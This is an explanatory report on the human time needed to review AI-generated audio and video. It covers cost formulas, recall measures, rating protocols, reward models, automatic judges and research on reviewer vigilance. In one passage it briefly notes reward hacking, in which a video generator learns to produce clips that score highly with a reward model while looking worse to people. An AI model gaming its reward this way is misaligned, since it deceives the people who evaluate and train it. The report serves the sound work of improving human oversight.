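# Reviewing audio and video outputs of AI models when people cannot skim them

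## Why checking audio and video takes as long as playing it

Generative AI models now produce speech, music and video as well as text. People check some of this output to train the models, to test them before release, and to find material in circulation that breaks a platform's rules. They can skim a page of text, but they have to play a recording to check it. Review time, meaning the hours of human attention needed to check a set of recordings, therefore grows with the length of the recordings.

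Companies and researchers reduce review time by speeding up playback, sampling, using transcripts and still frames, screening automatically, and marking suspect minutes for reviewers. With each method, the reviewer gets less than the whole recording at normal speed, so each can miss harm that full playback might have caught.

### Skimming a page and skimming a recording

A reader can see a whole printed page at once, jump from a heading to a name to the last line, and decide in a second or two which paragraph deserves attention. A text search finds every instance of a word with no reading at all. Listeners can't scan sound this way because they hear only a sliver of it at any instant. *SpeechSkimmer* (Arons, 1997) describes a system built at the MIT Media Lab for moving quickly through recorded speech. It starts from the observation that people speak faster than they write but listen more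 slowly than they read, so recording a message instead of writing it saves the speaker time but takes more of the listener's.

*A Document Skimmer*, a University of North Carolina project page about software that reads documents aloud, compares listening to a document to looking through a soda straw. The listener cannot scan for an overview or search for one fact, and conventional text-reading software can jump only by a line or a page. A listener who doesn't want to skip anything can finish sooner only by speeding up the voice.

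Video is a little easier to skim than audio, because a paused film still shows a picture and a viewer who drags the playhead along the timeline sees scenes go by. *Hands-On Demonstration* (Arons, 1995) accordingly ranked speech as harder to skim than images, text or even video. But the frames seen while skimming carry no sound and very little motion, so a reviewer who is also responsible for the soundtrack can go no faster than listening allows.

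Speech recognition is now widely available, as *AI-Guided Learning* (2026) notes, although Arons thought in 1997 that automatic transcripts of spontaneous speech would stay impractical for the foreseeable future. Transcripts make the words of a recording searchable, but they drop emphasis, emotion and irony, and the transcript of a long recording is itself very long. Live speech is even harder to check because nobody can skip ahead in it. Built In's *Are Content Moderators Ready for Voice-Based Chat Rooms?* quotes the moderation researcher Aaron Jiang, who says that text moderators assume there is something to remove, whereas words in a live voice room are gone once someone has said them.

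### Who has to listen and watch

Raters do a large share of the reviewing. Developers pay them to compare or score a model's outputs, then use the scores to train or evaluate the model. Safety testers try to get a model to produce harmful output before release, and have to play whatever it produces. Platform moderators review what users upload, much of which is not AI-generated. At the review site Yelp (2024), for example, an automatic system flags suspect videos, and staff watch them and restore any that were flagged by mistake.

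Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) states that human reviewers assess whether Gemini's responses to users were low quality, inaccurate or harmful. To improve its services, Google lets them review some audio, video and shared screens from Gemini Live, the spoken version of the assistant, but only if the user has turned that on. Transcripts of the same conversations fall under a separate setting, so a user can share the transcripts for this purpose without sharing the audio, which leaves reviewers with only the text.

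People who judge an assistant's answers about what a camera sees may also have to watch the footage. *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026) reports on a lawsuit over Meta's AI glasses. The lawsuit draws on interviews that workers at Sama, an outsourcing company based in Kenya, gave to two Swedish newspapers. The workers described reviewing footage from the glasses, some of it intimate. Meta says it may review data from people who use its AI but disputes the allegations, and the plaintiffs have not proved them in court.

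No workforce could play all the audio and video being produced. Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, said that SynthID, the invisible watermark Google adds to AI-generated media, had marked 60,000 years of audio in three years, along with more than 100 billion images and videos. Playing that audio once at normal speed would take about 263,000 people working 2,000 hours each. Communications of the ACM repeats the long-standing figure that 500 hours of video are uploaded to YouTube every minute. Watching all of it as it arrives would take 30,000 people at any given time, day and night.

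### The cost formula

A short formula gives the review time for a set of recordings:

**H = N × k × (f × L / s + o)**

H is the total review time. N is the number of recordings, and k is the number of people who review each one. L is the length of a recording, f is the fraction of it that a reviewer plays, and s is the playback speed relative to normal, so s = 2 halves the playing time. The overhead o is the time a reviewer spends on each recording apart from playing it, which covers opening it, reading the instructions, deciding, and entering a verdict. The formula leaves out breaks, training and management.

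Google's *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API* lists a clip length of eight seconds for the Veo 3.1 video model. If one reviewer played 100,000 generated clips of that length in full at normal speed, with 10 seconds of overhead per clip, each clip would take 18 seconds and the whole set would take 500 hours.

Under the same conditions, reviewing a twenty-minute voice session takes 1,210 seconds, so reviewing 10,000 of them takes about 3,361 hours. That is nearly seven times as much work as in the previous example, with a tenth as many items.

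Changing one term at a time shows how differently the two sets respond.

| Change | Term | 100,000 clips of 8 seconds | 10,000 sessions of 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 500 hours | 3,361 hours |
| Play everything at 2x | s = 2 | 389 hours | 1,694 hours |
| Play a tenth of each recording | f = 0.1 | 300 hours | 361 hours |
| Check a tenth of the recordings | N divided by 10 | 50 hours | 336 hours |
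| Halve the overhead | o = 5 seconds | 361 hours | 3,347 hours |
| Add a second reviewer | k = 2 | 1,000 hours | 6,722 hours |

Doubling the playback speed saves almost half the work on the long sessions. It saves less than a quarter on the short clips, where overhead takes up more than half of the 500 hours, so a better-designed rating form saves more time there than faster playback.

Each way of saving time corresponds to a change in one term of the formula. Sampling recordings lowers N. So does a screening model, which scores recordings for likely harm and sends only some of them to a person. Playing only selected windows (continuous stretches of a recording) lowers f, and viewing only still frames lowers it almost to zero. Hints, marks on a video's timeline where a model suspects a violation, also lower f if the reviewer goes straight to them. A transcript acts like a higher s for the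 spoken words alone, since people read faster than they speak.

Reviewers have little control over the clip length L, and it is rising. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that Google's newer model produces clips of up to 15 seconds. *AI长视频时代来临* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that the video platform Higgsfield raised its limit from one minute to ten after connecting to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Checking the 100,000 clips would take 694 hours if each lasted 15 seconds and 16,944 hours if each lasted ten minutes.

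Published rating studies suggest realistic values for the other terms. In *NarrLV* (2025), a benchmark for generated video with a storyline, three annotators judged each pair and watched the videos in full, taking about three to six minutes per video. With k = 3, each video took about nine to eighteen minutes of attention in total. *PlaylistEval* (2026) asked people to choose between two answers to questions about very long videos, and cut f by showing them only the key moments that an AI model had retrieved. The study still took 87 hours of annotation, and its annotators were unlikely to notice a relevant moment that the model had failed to retrieve.

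Overhead can be much larger than 10 seconds. Raters in *Verify What Matters* (2026), a paper on generating long videos, had 720 seconds of video to play in one part of the study and 480 in the other. Total session times, which also included reading requirements, deliberating and entering ratings, were comparable, so the raters with less video must have spent roughly four minutes longer on those other tasks.

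Treating the overhead o as constant is also a simplification. *Dense-Captioning Events in Videos* (2017) had 112 workers write timestamped descriptions of videos, which is more work than giving a safety verdict. The player offered 2x speed by default, but the median worker watched at normal speed, and labelling took a median of 1.46 times the video's length and a mean of 2.88 times. When reviewers have to replay passages and write down what happened, the overhead also grows with the length of the recording, and checking takes longer than playing it.

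The formula gives the time a task needs if reviewers follow their instructions, but many do not. In *SLVMEval*, Matsuda, Kudo and colleagues (2026) asked crowd workers to compare long videos averaging 19 minutes, some of which the researchers had deliberately damaged. They warn that answers to such tasks are often unreliable when workers skip large portions. For the part of the task that checked the damage, their software therefore disabled the answer buttons until the worker had moved the playhead to the damaged stretch and confirmed having looked at it. They excluded 227 of their 736 workers as unreliable, partly on the basis of abnormally short completion times. Low pay probably contributed to the problem. The pay was 408,520 yen for 3,793 tasks, or about 108 yen for each pair of videos. At a Japanese minimum wage, that pays for a few minutes of work, while playing two average videos takes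 about 38 minutes. An organisation that budgets for f = 1 may therefore get reviews with a much lower f.

### Measuring what reviewers catch

A review should be judged on its accuracy as well as the hours it takes, and four measures describe that accuracy. Suppose a company holds 1,000 recordings, of which 20 are harmful. A reviewer marks 25 as harmful and is right about 15 of them.

- **Prevalence** is the share of all items that are harmful: 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Platforms often count views instead of items, and a harmful video that millions watch then weighs more than one that nobody opens.
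- **Recall** is the share of harmful items that the reviewer catches: 15 of 20, or 75%.
- **Miss rate** is one minus recall: 5 of 20, or 25%.
- **Precision** is the share of marked items that are in fact harmful: 15 of 25, or 60%.

Accuracy is a poor guide when harm is rare. A reviewer who approved all 1,000 recordings without playing any would be right 98% of the time but catch none of the harmful ones, for a recall of zero. Recall is the hardest of these figures to know in practice because it requires a count of the harmful recordings that everyone missed. Recall can also be measured over harmful moments instead of whole recordings, and the results can differ. A reviewer who finds one of three slurs in a recording has caught the recording but missed two of the harmful moments.

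Arons reports a test of software that picked out emphasised passages in speech so that a listener could jump between them. Its precision was high but its recall was poor: 82% of the passages it chose fell at real boundaries in the talk's structure, and it found only 25% of those boundaries. Someone relying on it would hear mostly worthwhile excerpts and have no reason to suspect how much was missing.

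At a given recall, lower precision means more recordings for reviewers to play. The number of items that a screening model flags, which becomes N for the reviewers, equals the number of harmful items times recall, divided by precision. In the example, that is 20 × 0.75 / 0.6 = 25. If precision fell to 10% at the same recall, reviewers would have to play 150 recordings to find the same 15 harmful ones. Yelp deliberately accepts some false alarms and has staff weed them out, so that its automatic system can keep recall high. It also reports that large volumes of false alarms take time and frustrate the people who handle them.

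### The forms harm takes in time

What a shortcut misses depends on how the harm is spread through the recording.

*Brief harm* lasts only a few seconds, such as one slur in a twenty-minute voice session or one violent shot in a long video. A reviewer who plays only part of the recording is likely to miss it. Two seconds is one six-hundredth of twenty minutes, so a few short samples will usually not include it, and still frames taken every ten seconds can fall before and after it. Faster playback also makes it easier to miss, because at 2x a two-second shot is on screen for one second. A transcript should make the slur easier to find if the software recognised the word, but it doesn't help with the violent shot.

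*Continuous harm* runs through most or all of the recording, as when a voice imitates a real person without consent or an assistant speaks to a caller with steady contempt. Reviewers lose little by checking only a sample of windows, since almost any window contains the problem. Transcripts are likely to miss it, because the words may be harmless when the violation is in the voice.

*Distributed harm* appears only when the reviewer puts several things together, often separate moments in a recording. For example, a caller mentions a heart medicine in the third minute, and in the seventeenth the assistant recommends a remedy that is dangerous to take with it. Neither passage looks wrong alone, so reviewers are likely to miss the harm if they rely on isolated windows, screening models that score a recording piece by piece, or hints that point to single moments. A full transcript keeps both passages,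 but a reader who skims it may not connect them.

Two of the kinds of damage that Matsuda and colleagues applied to their videos have this structure, although they concern quality, not safety. In one, the researchers moved five consecutive clips to random positions. Every clip remained intact, so only someone following the order of events could see the fault. In the other, they removed five clips. The safety equivalent would be an instructional video that leaves out the step where the user switches off the power, so that a hint has no harmful moment to mark.

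Distributed harm can also come from the combination of picture and sound at a single moment. A friendly voice says "now add the second one" while the picture shows which two household chemicals to mix, or a cheerful song plays over footage of a real attack. The transcript of the first is harmless, and still frames of the second could pass for news coverage. A reviewer who uses only the transcript or only silent frames is likely to miss this kind of harm, as is a screening system that scores the soundtrack and images separately. Having both the transcript and the frames helps only if they are aligned closely enough to show which words went with which picture.

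## How people rate generated video and speech

Developers use people's ratings of generated video and speech partly to train a *reward model*, a system that predicts which output a person would prefer. Raters mostly judge quality, such as whether movement looks natural, and most clips they play last a few seconds.

### What a rater sees and answers

In a typical study, several models generate a video from each written prompt, and the researchers pair up the results. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a large collection of this kind, built partly by staff of Kuaishou, the company behind the Kling video model. Twelve models turned 16,000 prompts into 108,000 videos of three to six seconds, which the researchers arranged into 182,000 pairs. For each pair, annotators decided which video looked better, which had better motion and which matched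 the prompt more closely, with ties allowed on each question. They also scored each video from 1 to 5. Three people judged every pair independently, and another reviewer settled disagreements.

These annotators' guidelines also listed disturbing content under visual quality and required them to flag anything unsafe, which the researchers then removed from the dataset. A reward model trained on the remaining videos therefore has few unsafe examples from which to learn to score such videos lower.

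Listeners rating speech hear samples one after another because they cannot judge two voices talking at once. *TTSDS2* (2025), a benchmark for synthetic speech, describes the usual rating formats. For a mean opinion score (MOS), each listener rates a single sample from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and researchers average the ratings. For a comparison MOS, the listener hears samples A and B and rates A against B from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). In tests of voice cloning, listeners rate how similar two speakers sound.

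Context and order can both affect how people rate a voice. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026), listeners first heard what the caller had said, then the same reply from two agents. Some listeners heard each pair in the opposite order, to cancel out any advantage of coming first. One group judged human-likeness and another judged conversational preference. In the first of two experiments, each group had nine to eleven listeners per comparison. The two groups' verdicts diverged, so the voice judged more human-like is not always the one people prefer in conversation.

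Detailed questions can also lead raters to revise their first impression. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of speech in Indian languages, therefore locked each rater's overall choice before showing six detailed questions about the same pair.

### Comparing two clips or scoring one

Many researchers prefer comparisons to ratings because people use rating scales differently. In *Evaling Video Slop*, a talk about video evaluation at the chatbot company Character.ai, Bril (2026) gives the example of a video whose storytelling different people might score four, five, six or eight out of ten. They would more easily agree on which of two videos tells the better story.

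Liu and colleagues could test this because their annotators had both scored videos and compared them. The reward models they trained on the comparisons consistently made better predictions than those they trained on the scores, but the margin was small. On a benchmark of newer videos, with ties left out, the comparison model picked the preferred video 72.6% of the time and the score model 70.2%.

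Scores also become less informative as outputs improve. *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results* (2025) points out that two good systems can have different flaws and still deserve the same mark out of five.

*SoliReward* (2025) reports evidence on the other side. Five annotators labelled the same material by giving yes-or-no verdicts on single videos and by comparing pairs. They agreed 77.3% of the time on single videos and 54.7% on pairs. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.49 for single videos and 0.35 for pairs. This is consistent with Bril's point, because a yes-or-no question leaves much less room for personal scales than a mark out of ten. I expect the single-video format to suit safety review better, because reviewers usually need a yes-or-no verdict on one recording, and knowing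 which of two clips is worse doesn't settle whether either should be blocked.

Comparisons also require many judgments as the number of models grows. For each prompt, n models form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the nine models in *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) produced 36 pairs to compare but only nine videos to score.

### How far raters agree

In *WorldJen*, Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026) had seven annotators compare clips of about five or eight seconds from six video models. The annotators cast 2,696 votes and had to pick a winner each time, so guessing would have produced 50% agreement. They agreed with each other 66.9% of the time on average, with an alpha of 0.27. One of them, a co-author, judged all 750 pairs twice and gave the same answer 89.7% of the time, so much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in taste rather than carelessness.

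Training helps. *RoboJudge* (2026), a study of generated robot videos, gave annotators four practice rounds of 100 videos each. The share of scores that matched exactly rose from 32.8% to 52.9%.

In *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), training raised agreement among raters on all six questions. Agreement was lowest, both before and after training, on "ethical robustness" (toxicity, fairness and bias), where alpha rose only from 0.06 to 0.11. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to get safety verdicts from preference raters. However, the prompts came from a general benchmark, and many pairs of videos probably had no ethical difference to judge.

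People agree much more when the question is concrete and the cases are clear. In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke, 2026), two annotators judged whether a security operator would need to look at each clip, and they agreed on 29 of the 30 clips they both rated. The clips came from films and online video, and most were clear-cut, so the result is weak evidence of how often people agree on borderline cases.

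### Whether raters watched, and for how long

The WorldJen interface kept its vote buttons disabled until both videos were playing and ten seconds had passed, long enough to play an eight-second clip once in full. A timer like this prevents instant votes but can't confirm that anyone was watching. Longer clips would also need longer timers, because ten seconds is less than 2% of a ten-minute video.

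Mokhtari and colleagues logged how much of each clip their two annotators played and how long they were active. One annotator played at least 84% of every clip. The other played 70% of one clip and at least 80% of each of the others. They spent a median of 2.6 and 1.8 minutes per clip, including the time to mark when each incident happened and whether they had relied on sight, sound or speech. They used sound or speech for 86% and 94% of the clips they thought needed review, so playing clips to the end with the sound off would have removed evidence they relied on.

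Other studies test attention with planted questions. *Reward Lightning* (2026) included 5% trap pairs and discarded all data from annotators who failed them. *Animation2Code* (2026) had people compare short animations. Of the 93 recruits, 18 passed an openly stated attention check but failed a hidden one, and the researchers kept only 65. They estimated that about 30 rounds would take 15 minutes, or half a minute per judgement.

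Attentive listeners may still be unable to judge the speech they hear. *Pairwise Evaluation of Accent Similarity in Speech Synthesis* (2025) rejected between 12% and 25% of listeners, depending on the test, who had passed the attention checks but couldn't identify the accent they were supposed to judge.

Developers disclose much less about how long annotators spend on each judgement than about how many labels they collect. The annotation appendix by Liu and colleagues covers training, guidelines and disputes, but gives no time per judgement and mentions no check that annotators played the clips to the end. *Seedance 1.0* (2025), ByteDance's report on its video model, says that annotators picked the best and worst videos on one dimension at a time. *Seedance 2.0* (2026), the report on a later version, cites a public leaderboard where users vote between two anonymous models. The model's image-to-video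 score is based on 6,998 votes, but the vote count doesn't show how much of each clip the voters watched.

### From votes to a reward model

A reward model gives each video a number, r. The standard method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, turns the difference between two numbers into the probability that a person prefers video A to video B:

**P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))**

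Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 73%. Training penalises the model by −ln(P), where P is the probability it gave to the actual winner. The penalty is 0.31 if the annotators chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. In the second case, training raises B's score relative to A's, eventually putting B ahead. Liu and colleagues used an extended version that also assigns a probability to ties. Developers can use the reward model in place of people to score new videos while they train the generator.

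A vote does not include which second of the video decided it, so the model cannot learn this from the vote alone. Filtering before training can remove more information. *GenRM-Flow* (2026) filtered out annotations with low agreement when building its set of 84,597 pairs. This removes noise, but it can also discard the annotation of the only rater who noticed a brief fault.

Liu and colleagues' final reward model picked the video people preferred in 73.6% of pairs without ties. VideoScore, an older reward model, was right 71.7% of the time on clips from earlier generators but 50.2% of the time on newer ones, which is no better than chance. Liu and colleagues also warn of *reward hacking*, where the generator learns to produce videos that score highly but look markedly worse to people. For both reasons, developers have to keep collecting human ratings.

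### Getting by with fewer comparisons

Zhang and colleagues nearly halved the number of comparisons used to rank five video models. Annotators began with 200 of the 2,000 possible pairs, chosen because they were hard to separate with automatic metrics. The software then estimated each model's strength from the votes, skipped pairs between models that were clearly far apart, and stopped once the ranking had stayed the same for several batches. On average, each annotator judged 1,068 pairs, about 53% of the full set, and the rankings were comparable to those from full annotation.

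The software skipped many of Gen2's comparisons because the model was so far ahead. This made Gen2's score less certain, but even the low end of the estimate kept it in first place.

Skipping pairs works here because the aim was to rank five models, and the skipped pairs would have added little to the ranking. But if a skipped pair includes a harmful video, reviewers might never see it, so I wouldn't count this as a way to halve the cost of safety review.

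### What changes when clips last ten minutes

The protocols above were developed on very short clips. In *FIRM-Video* (2026), which combined two human preference datasets, the median video lasted 3.3 seconds. The cost formula shows how these protocols scale to longer recordings. Suppose three raters judge each item, playing everything once at normal speed and spending another 10 seconds on each judgement. Six models have each produced one clip for a prompt, and raters play paired clips one after the other.

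| Task | Eight-second clips | Ten-minute clips |
|---|---|---|
| Score one clip | 54 seconds | 30.5 minutes |
| Compare one pair | 78 seconds | 60.5 minutes |
| Score all six clips | 5.4 minutes | 3.1 hours |
| Compare all 15 pairs | 19.5 minutes | 15.1 hours |

At these rates, labelling 182,000 pairs of eight-second clips would take about 3,900 hours, or a year's work for two people. Getting the same number of votes on ten-minute clips would take about 184,000 hours, or a year's work for 92 people.

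Playing two videos side by side avoids doubling the viewing time, but the rater has to watch two pictures at once. It also doesn't work when the soundtrack matters, as in *T2AV-Compass* (2025), where annotators judged whether picture and sound fitted together.

Longer clips are also harder to remember. After two eight-second clips, a rater saw the start of the first one 16 seconds ago and can replay both in another 16. After two ten-minute clips, the rater saw that start 20 minutes ago, and checking it properly may take another 20 minutes. I expect raters to rely instead on the last few minutes and a general impression.

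A single score also doesn't show where a fault is. In *Emilia2* (2026), raters heard complete long recordings and scored naturalness separately from how well the speech followed its instructions. On the instruction scale, a recording with minor or localised deviations still earned a 4 out of 5. Suppose three of ten raters noticed one badly wrong sentence and gave a 4, while the rest gave a 5. The average would be 4.7, and a reader couldn't tell from it that one sentence was badly wrong.

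One remedy is to rate the recording in pieces. *Long-Form Speech Generation with Spoken Language Models* (2024) collected 24 ratings for each time slice of its long outputs and six for each short output. Rating slices can show when the speech starts to deteriorate, but a person who hears only one slice can't notice that it contradicts another. Bril likewise recommends checking each six-second clip before joining it to the rest of a long video, but the video still needs later checks on story, pacing and sound.

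Raters can also mark the fault themselves. Annotators for *VF-Eval* (2025) chose a type of error and marked the area of the video where it appeared. In the accent study, asking listeners to highlight differences nearly doubled the length of the test. But the best design, which combined highlighting with transcripts and screening of listeners, needed as few as five valid submissions to tell two systems apart. A slower task may therefore take less work overall if it needs fewer people.

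### How well automatic judges match people

Automatic judges are attractive mainly because they are fast. Bril's judge scores a 15-second video in about three seconds. However, its first version gave a four-second shot 9.2 for camera work, although the camera never moved. Bril concluded that the judge had learned to give glossy visuals high scores.

AI judges do better when they rank whole models. In *RAVEN-Eval*, Jia, Qian and colleagues (2026) combined the verdicts of three general-purpose AI models and compared the resulting rankings with those of five human experts. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.87 for videos made from text and 0.82 to 0.90 for videos made from images. Without a checklist written for each task, the correlation for videos made from text fell to 0.75.

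The judges saw only eight frames from each video, and the videos had no sound. Eight evenly spaced frames from a ten-minute video would be 75 seconds apart. The judge in WorldJen sorted six models into the same three tiers as the human annotators did, but it checked motion and physics using only about the first two seconds of each clip. Neither the judge nor the annotators assessed sound.

For speech, *How Reliable Are Predicted MOS for Reproducing Human System-Level Preferences* (2026) tested software that predicts listeners' scores for speech-enhancement systems, which clean up recordings. Even the best combination of predictors, chosen with hindsight, got about 17% of comparisons between systems wrong. Automated judges can fail entirely on finer qualities. In *Beyond Naturalness* (2026), one small audio model, Step Audio 2 Mini, judged linguistic qualities such as intonation, and its judgments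 had correlations with human labels between −0.13 and 0.13, none distinguishable from zero.

A high rank correlation between models is weaker evidence than it seems for anyone checking individual recordings. Rankings average over many clips, so errors in opposite directions largely cancel out, which can't happen when judging whether a single recording is acceptable. The reward model of Liu and colleagues, one of the better ones on newer videos, still picked the wrong video in about a quarter of individual pairs.

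## What reviewers miss when they watch everything

Playing every recording in full at normal speed is the slowest way to review, and viewers still miss things in plain sight. A fair test of a shortcut therefore measures how much more it misses than full playback. If full playback catches 80% of harmful recordings and sampling catches 70%, sampling misses 30% of them, but its recall is only ten percentage points lower than that of full playback.

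Psychologists have studied three reasons people miss things even when they watch everything. Their attention declines over a long session, they overlook rare targets more often than common ones, and they fail to see unexpected events while concentrating on something else.

### Attention over a long watch

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to study why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a laboratory version of the job, called the clock test. *The neuroelectrophysiological and behavioral effects of transcranial direct current stimulation* describes a modern version, in which a dot moves one step around a circle every two seconds and the viewer presses a button whenever it jumps two steps at once. The dot jumps 32 times in about 33 minutes, or roughly once in every 31 moves.

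Mackworth's sessions lasted two hours. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies. In many later experiments the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

The same chapter reports that people detect signals better the longer they last, up to about four seconds, so a two-second shot is harder to catch than a four-second one. People also detect sounds more reliably than sights, partly because a viewer can look away from a screen, which is mildly encouraging for audio review. However, most of these experiments used simple signals, such as a slightly louder pulse, so the findings may not apply to recognising a threat in a conversation.

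*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of this research. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. In another experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Breaks on that schedule would add 10% to review time.

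Researchers still disagree about what declines. *Signal detection theory* separates a viewer's sensitivity (how well they can tell targets from everything else) from their criterion (how sure they want to be before reporting one). Both can be calculated from H, the share of targets that the viewer reports, and F, the share of non-targets that the viewer reports by mistake:

**Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

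**Criterion: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2**

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher c means the viewer is more reluctant to report a problem. The table uses invented numbers to show two ways a reviewer's recall can fall.

| Reviewer | Harmful items caught | Harmless items marked harmful | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
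| At the start | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Later, more reluctant | 69% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Later, less sensitive | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |

A reviewer who has become reluctant to report problems can have the same recall as one who has become less able to detect them, but the remedies probably differ. Instructions to report doubtful cases may help the reluctant reviewer, though they will produce more false alarms, while the less sensitive reviewer needs rest or a clearer picture. Klein and Feltmate describe evidence for both kinds of decline and add a third possibility, that the viewer has stopped paying attention for a while. In the figures, these lapses look like a mixture of the other two.

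Evidence from real work is mixed. *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* reports a study in which 40 radiologists and residents read 60 bone examinations, half of them with fractures, before and after a day of clinical reading. They were at least 4% less accurate after the day's work. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* covers a re-analysis of several reading studies. Researchers found the largest decline in performance with 100 chest CT scans and no decline in sets of 27 to 50 mammograms.

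A breast-screening trial tested a way to offset radiologists' fatigue and found no benefit. Two radiologists usually read each mammogram, and the researchers reversed the batch order for one of them so that the two would be freshest at different points. If tiredness were causing many misses, this should have caught more cancers. But CancerNetwork's *No Decline in Breast Cancer Detection Rate of Mammogram Reader* gives detection rates of 0.87% with the reversed order and 0.88% without it. A decline is still reasonable to expect in long, monotonous review sessions, but its size can't be inferred from the clock test.

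Splitting the material into short clips doesn't remove the problem, because the length of the session also matters. A reviewer who spends 18 seconds on each eight-second clip reviews 200 an hour and may keep going all day.

### Rare harm

The classic experiment on rare targets is a simulated baggage check by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, as summarised in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* (Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer, 2014). People missed 7% of the targets when half of the trials contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

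Companies that test reviewers on a set with many harmful recordings could underestimate how many they will miss in a queue where such recordings are rarer. Suppose reviewers miss 7% of the harmful recordings in a practice set where half the recordings are harmful. At that rate, they would miss 70 of the 1,000 harmful recordings in a queue of 100,000. If their miss rate rose as it did in the baggage experiment, they would miss 300.

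Reviewers seem to miss things partly because people are slower to report what they don't expect. In an experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, viewers saw a row of six disks every two seconds and looked for one that was slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. When larger disks were more common, viewers caught more of them but also raised more false alarms.

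People's expectations about how often targets appear can persist after the frequency changes. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who trained with frequent targets later did better than people who trained with rare ones, whether targets in the later test were frequent or rare. Training new reviewers on many examples of harmful outputs may therefore help even if they will rarely see any at work.

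The effect should be weaker for safety testers, who see a lot of harmful outputs, and strongest for people checking ordinary output. If one clip in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer checking 200 an hour will come across one every five hours on average. The baggage experiment didn't test targets that rare, so its results can't be used to estimate the miss rate for that job.

### Harm outside the reviewer's task

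Viewers can also miss something large and obvious because they are watching something else, which psychologists call *inattentional blindness*. In the best-known demonstration, Simons and Chabris asked people to count the passes made by one of two basketball teams in a 75-second film. Partway through, a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the game. Of 192 viewers, 46% failed to notice. The gorilla was missed 56% of the time and the woman 35%.

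Expertise doesn't prevent this. Drew, Vo and Wolfe put an image of the gorilla into chest scans and asked radiologists to look for lung nodules, and 83% of the radiologists didn't report seeing it.

In a version much closer to video review, Näsholm and colleagues asked 171 people to watch staged security footage and describe anything suspicious aloud. While a group of actors argued, apparently dealt drugs and stole a bicycle, a woman appeared behind them for nine seconds. Some viewers were shown footage in which she left a parcel on the ground, while others were shown her dressed as a pirate with a parrot on her shoulder.

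Overall, 66% of viewers failed to report and correctly describe her afterwards. The failure rate was 55% for the security-relevant parcel and 79% for the pirate. Some of these viewers had noticed somebody but got the details wrong (one recalled a man with a saxophone). When any mention of a background figure counted as a success, the failure rate fell to 39% overall and 24% for the parcel.

The length of the footage, two minutes or 43, made no significant difference, nor did whether the viewers were novices or soldiers who regularly monitored such cameras. In a pilot test, all 20 people who were told what to look for saw it. So the picture was clear enough, and the viewers who missed it had their attention elsewhere.

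This applies to the preference raters who score looks, motion and faithfulness to the prompt and must also report unsafe content. Their main task resembles counting passes. Their guidelines mention harm, so it is not a complete surprise to them, and the parcel is a better comparison than the pirate. Still, a lack of safety reports from people who were mostly judging picture quality is weak evidence that the videos were safe. A separate viewing for safety would take more time but let the reviewer focus on one task.

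### Searching CCTV footage

Police officers who review security recordings do work that looks a lot like reviewing AI-generated video, but psychologists have rarely studied it. When Hillstrom, Hope and Nee (2008) surveyed the evidence for the UK Home Office in *Applying psychological science to the CCTV review process*, they found so little direct research that they relied heavily on studies of radar, baggage screening and similar jobs.

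Hillstrom and colleagues knew of only one study that had looked for a decline in attention during a long CCTV session. Tickner and Poulton had people watch prison footage for four hours with a ten-minute break, and performance improved. Hillstrom and colleagues warn that these viewers were inexperienced and apparently still learning what the targets looked like. The result is a reason for caution in applying Mackworth's numbers to video, but it hardly shows that experienced reviewers can work for four hours without a decline in attention.

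Tickner and Poulton also varied the number of screens. Viewers caught 100% of the target events with one screen, 84% with four and 76% with nine. Full viewing can therefore work very well when people watch a single picture for specified actions, such as someone throwing an object. The lower rates with four and nine screens suggest that reviewers who play clips side by side to save time will miss more, although the experiment did not test two screens.

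Hillstrom and colleagues recommend briefing reviewers fully on the investigation, because wrong expectations about what to look for make them perform worse. They also recommend training reviewers to consider alternative interpretations. Reviewers should take short, regular breaks and choose when to take them, since interrupting a complex task can cause errors.

They suggest periodic tests on footage made for the purpose, to check whether reviewers are still alert. They thought it unworkable for police to insert artificial targets into the real work, as other industries do, because this could compromise the footage as evidence.

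Companies reviewing AI outputs can usually measure recall by mixing known harmful recordings into the queue. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted recordings, their estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 87%. Planting also makes harmful recordings less rare. If 0.1% of the queue is harmful, adding one planted recording per hundred raises the prevalence about elevenfold and adds 1% more work, assuming the planted recordings are of typical length. The recall estimate will be too high if the planted violations are more blatant than the real ones.

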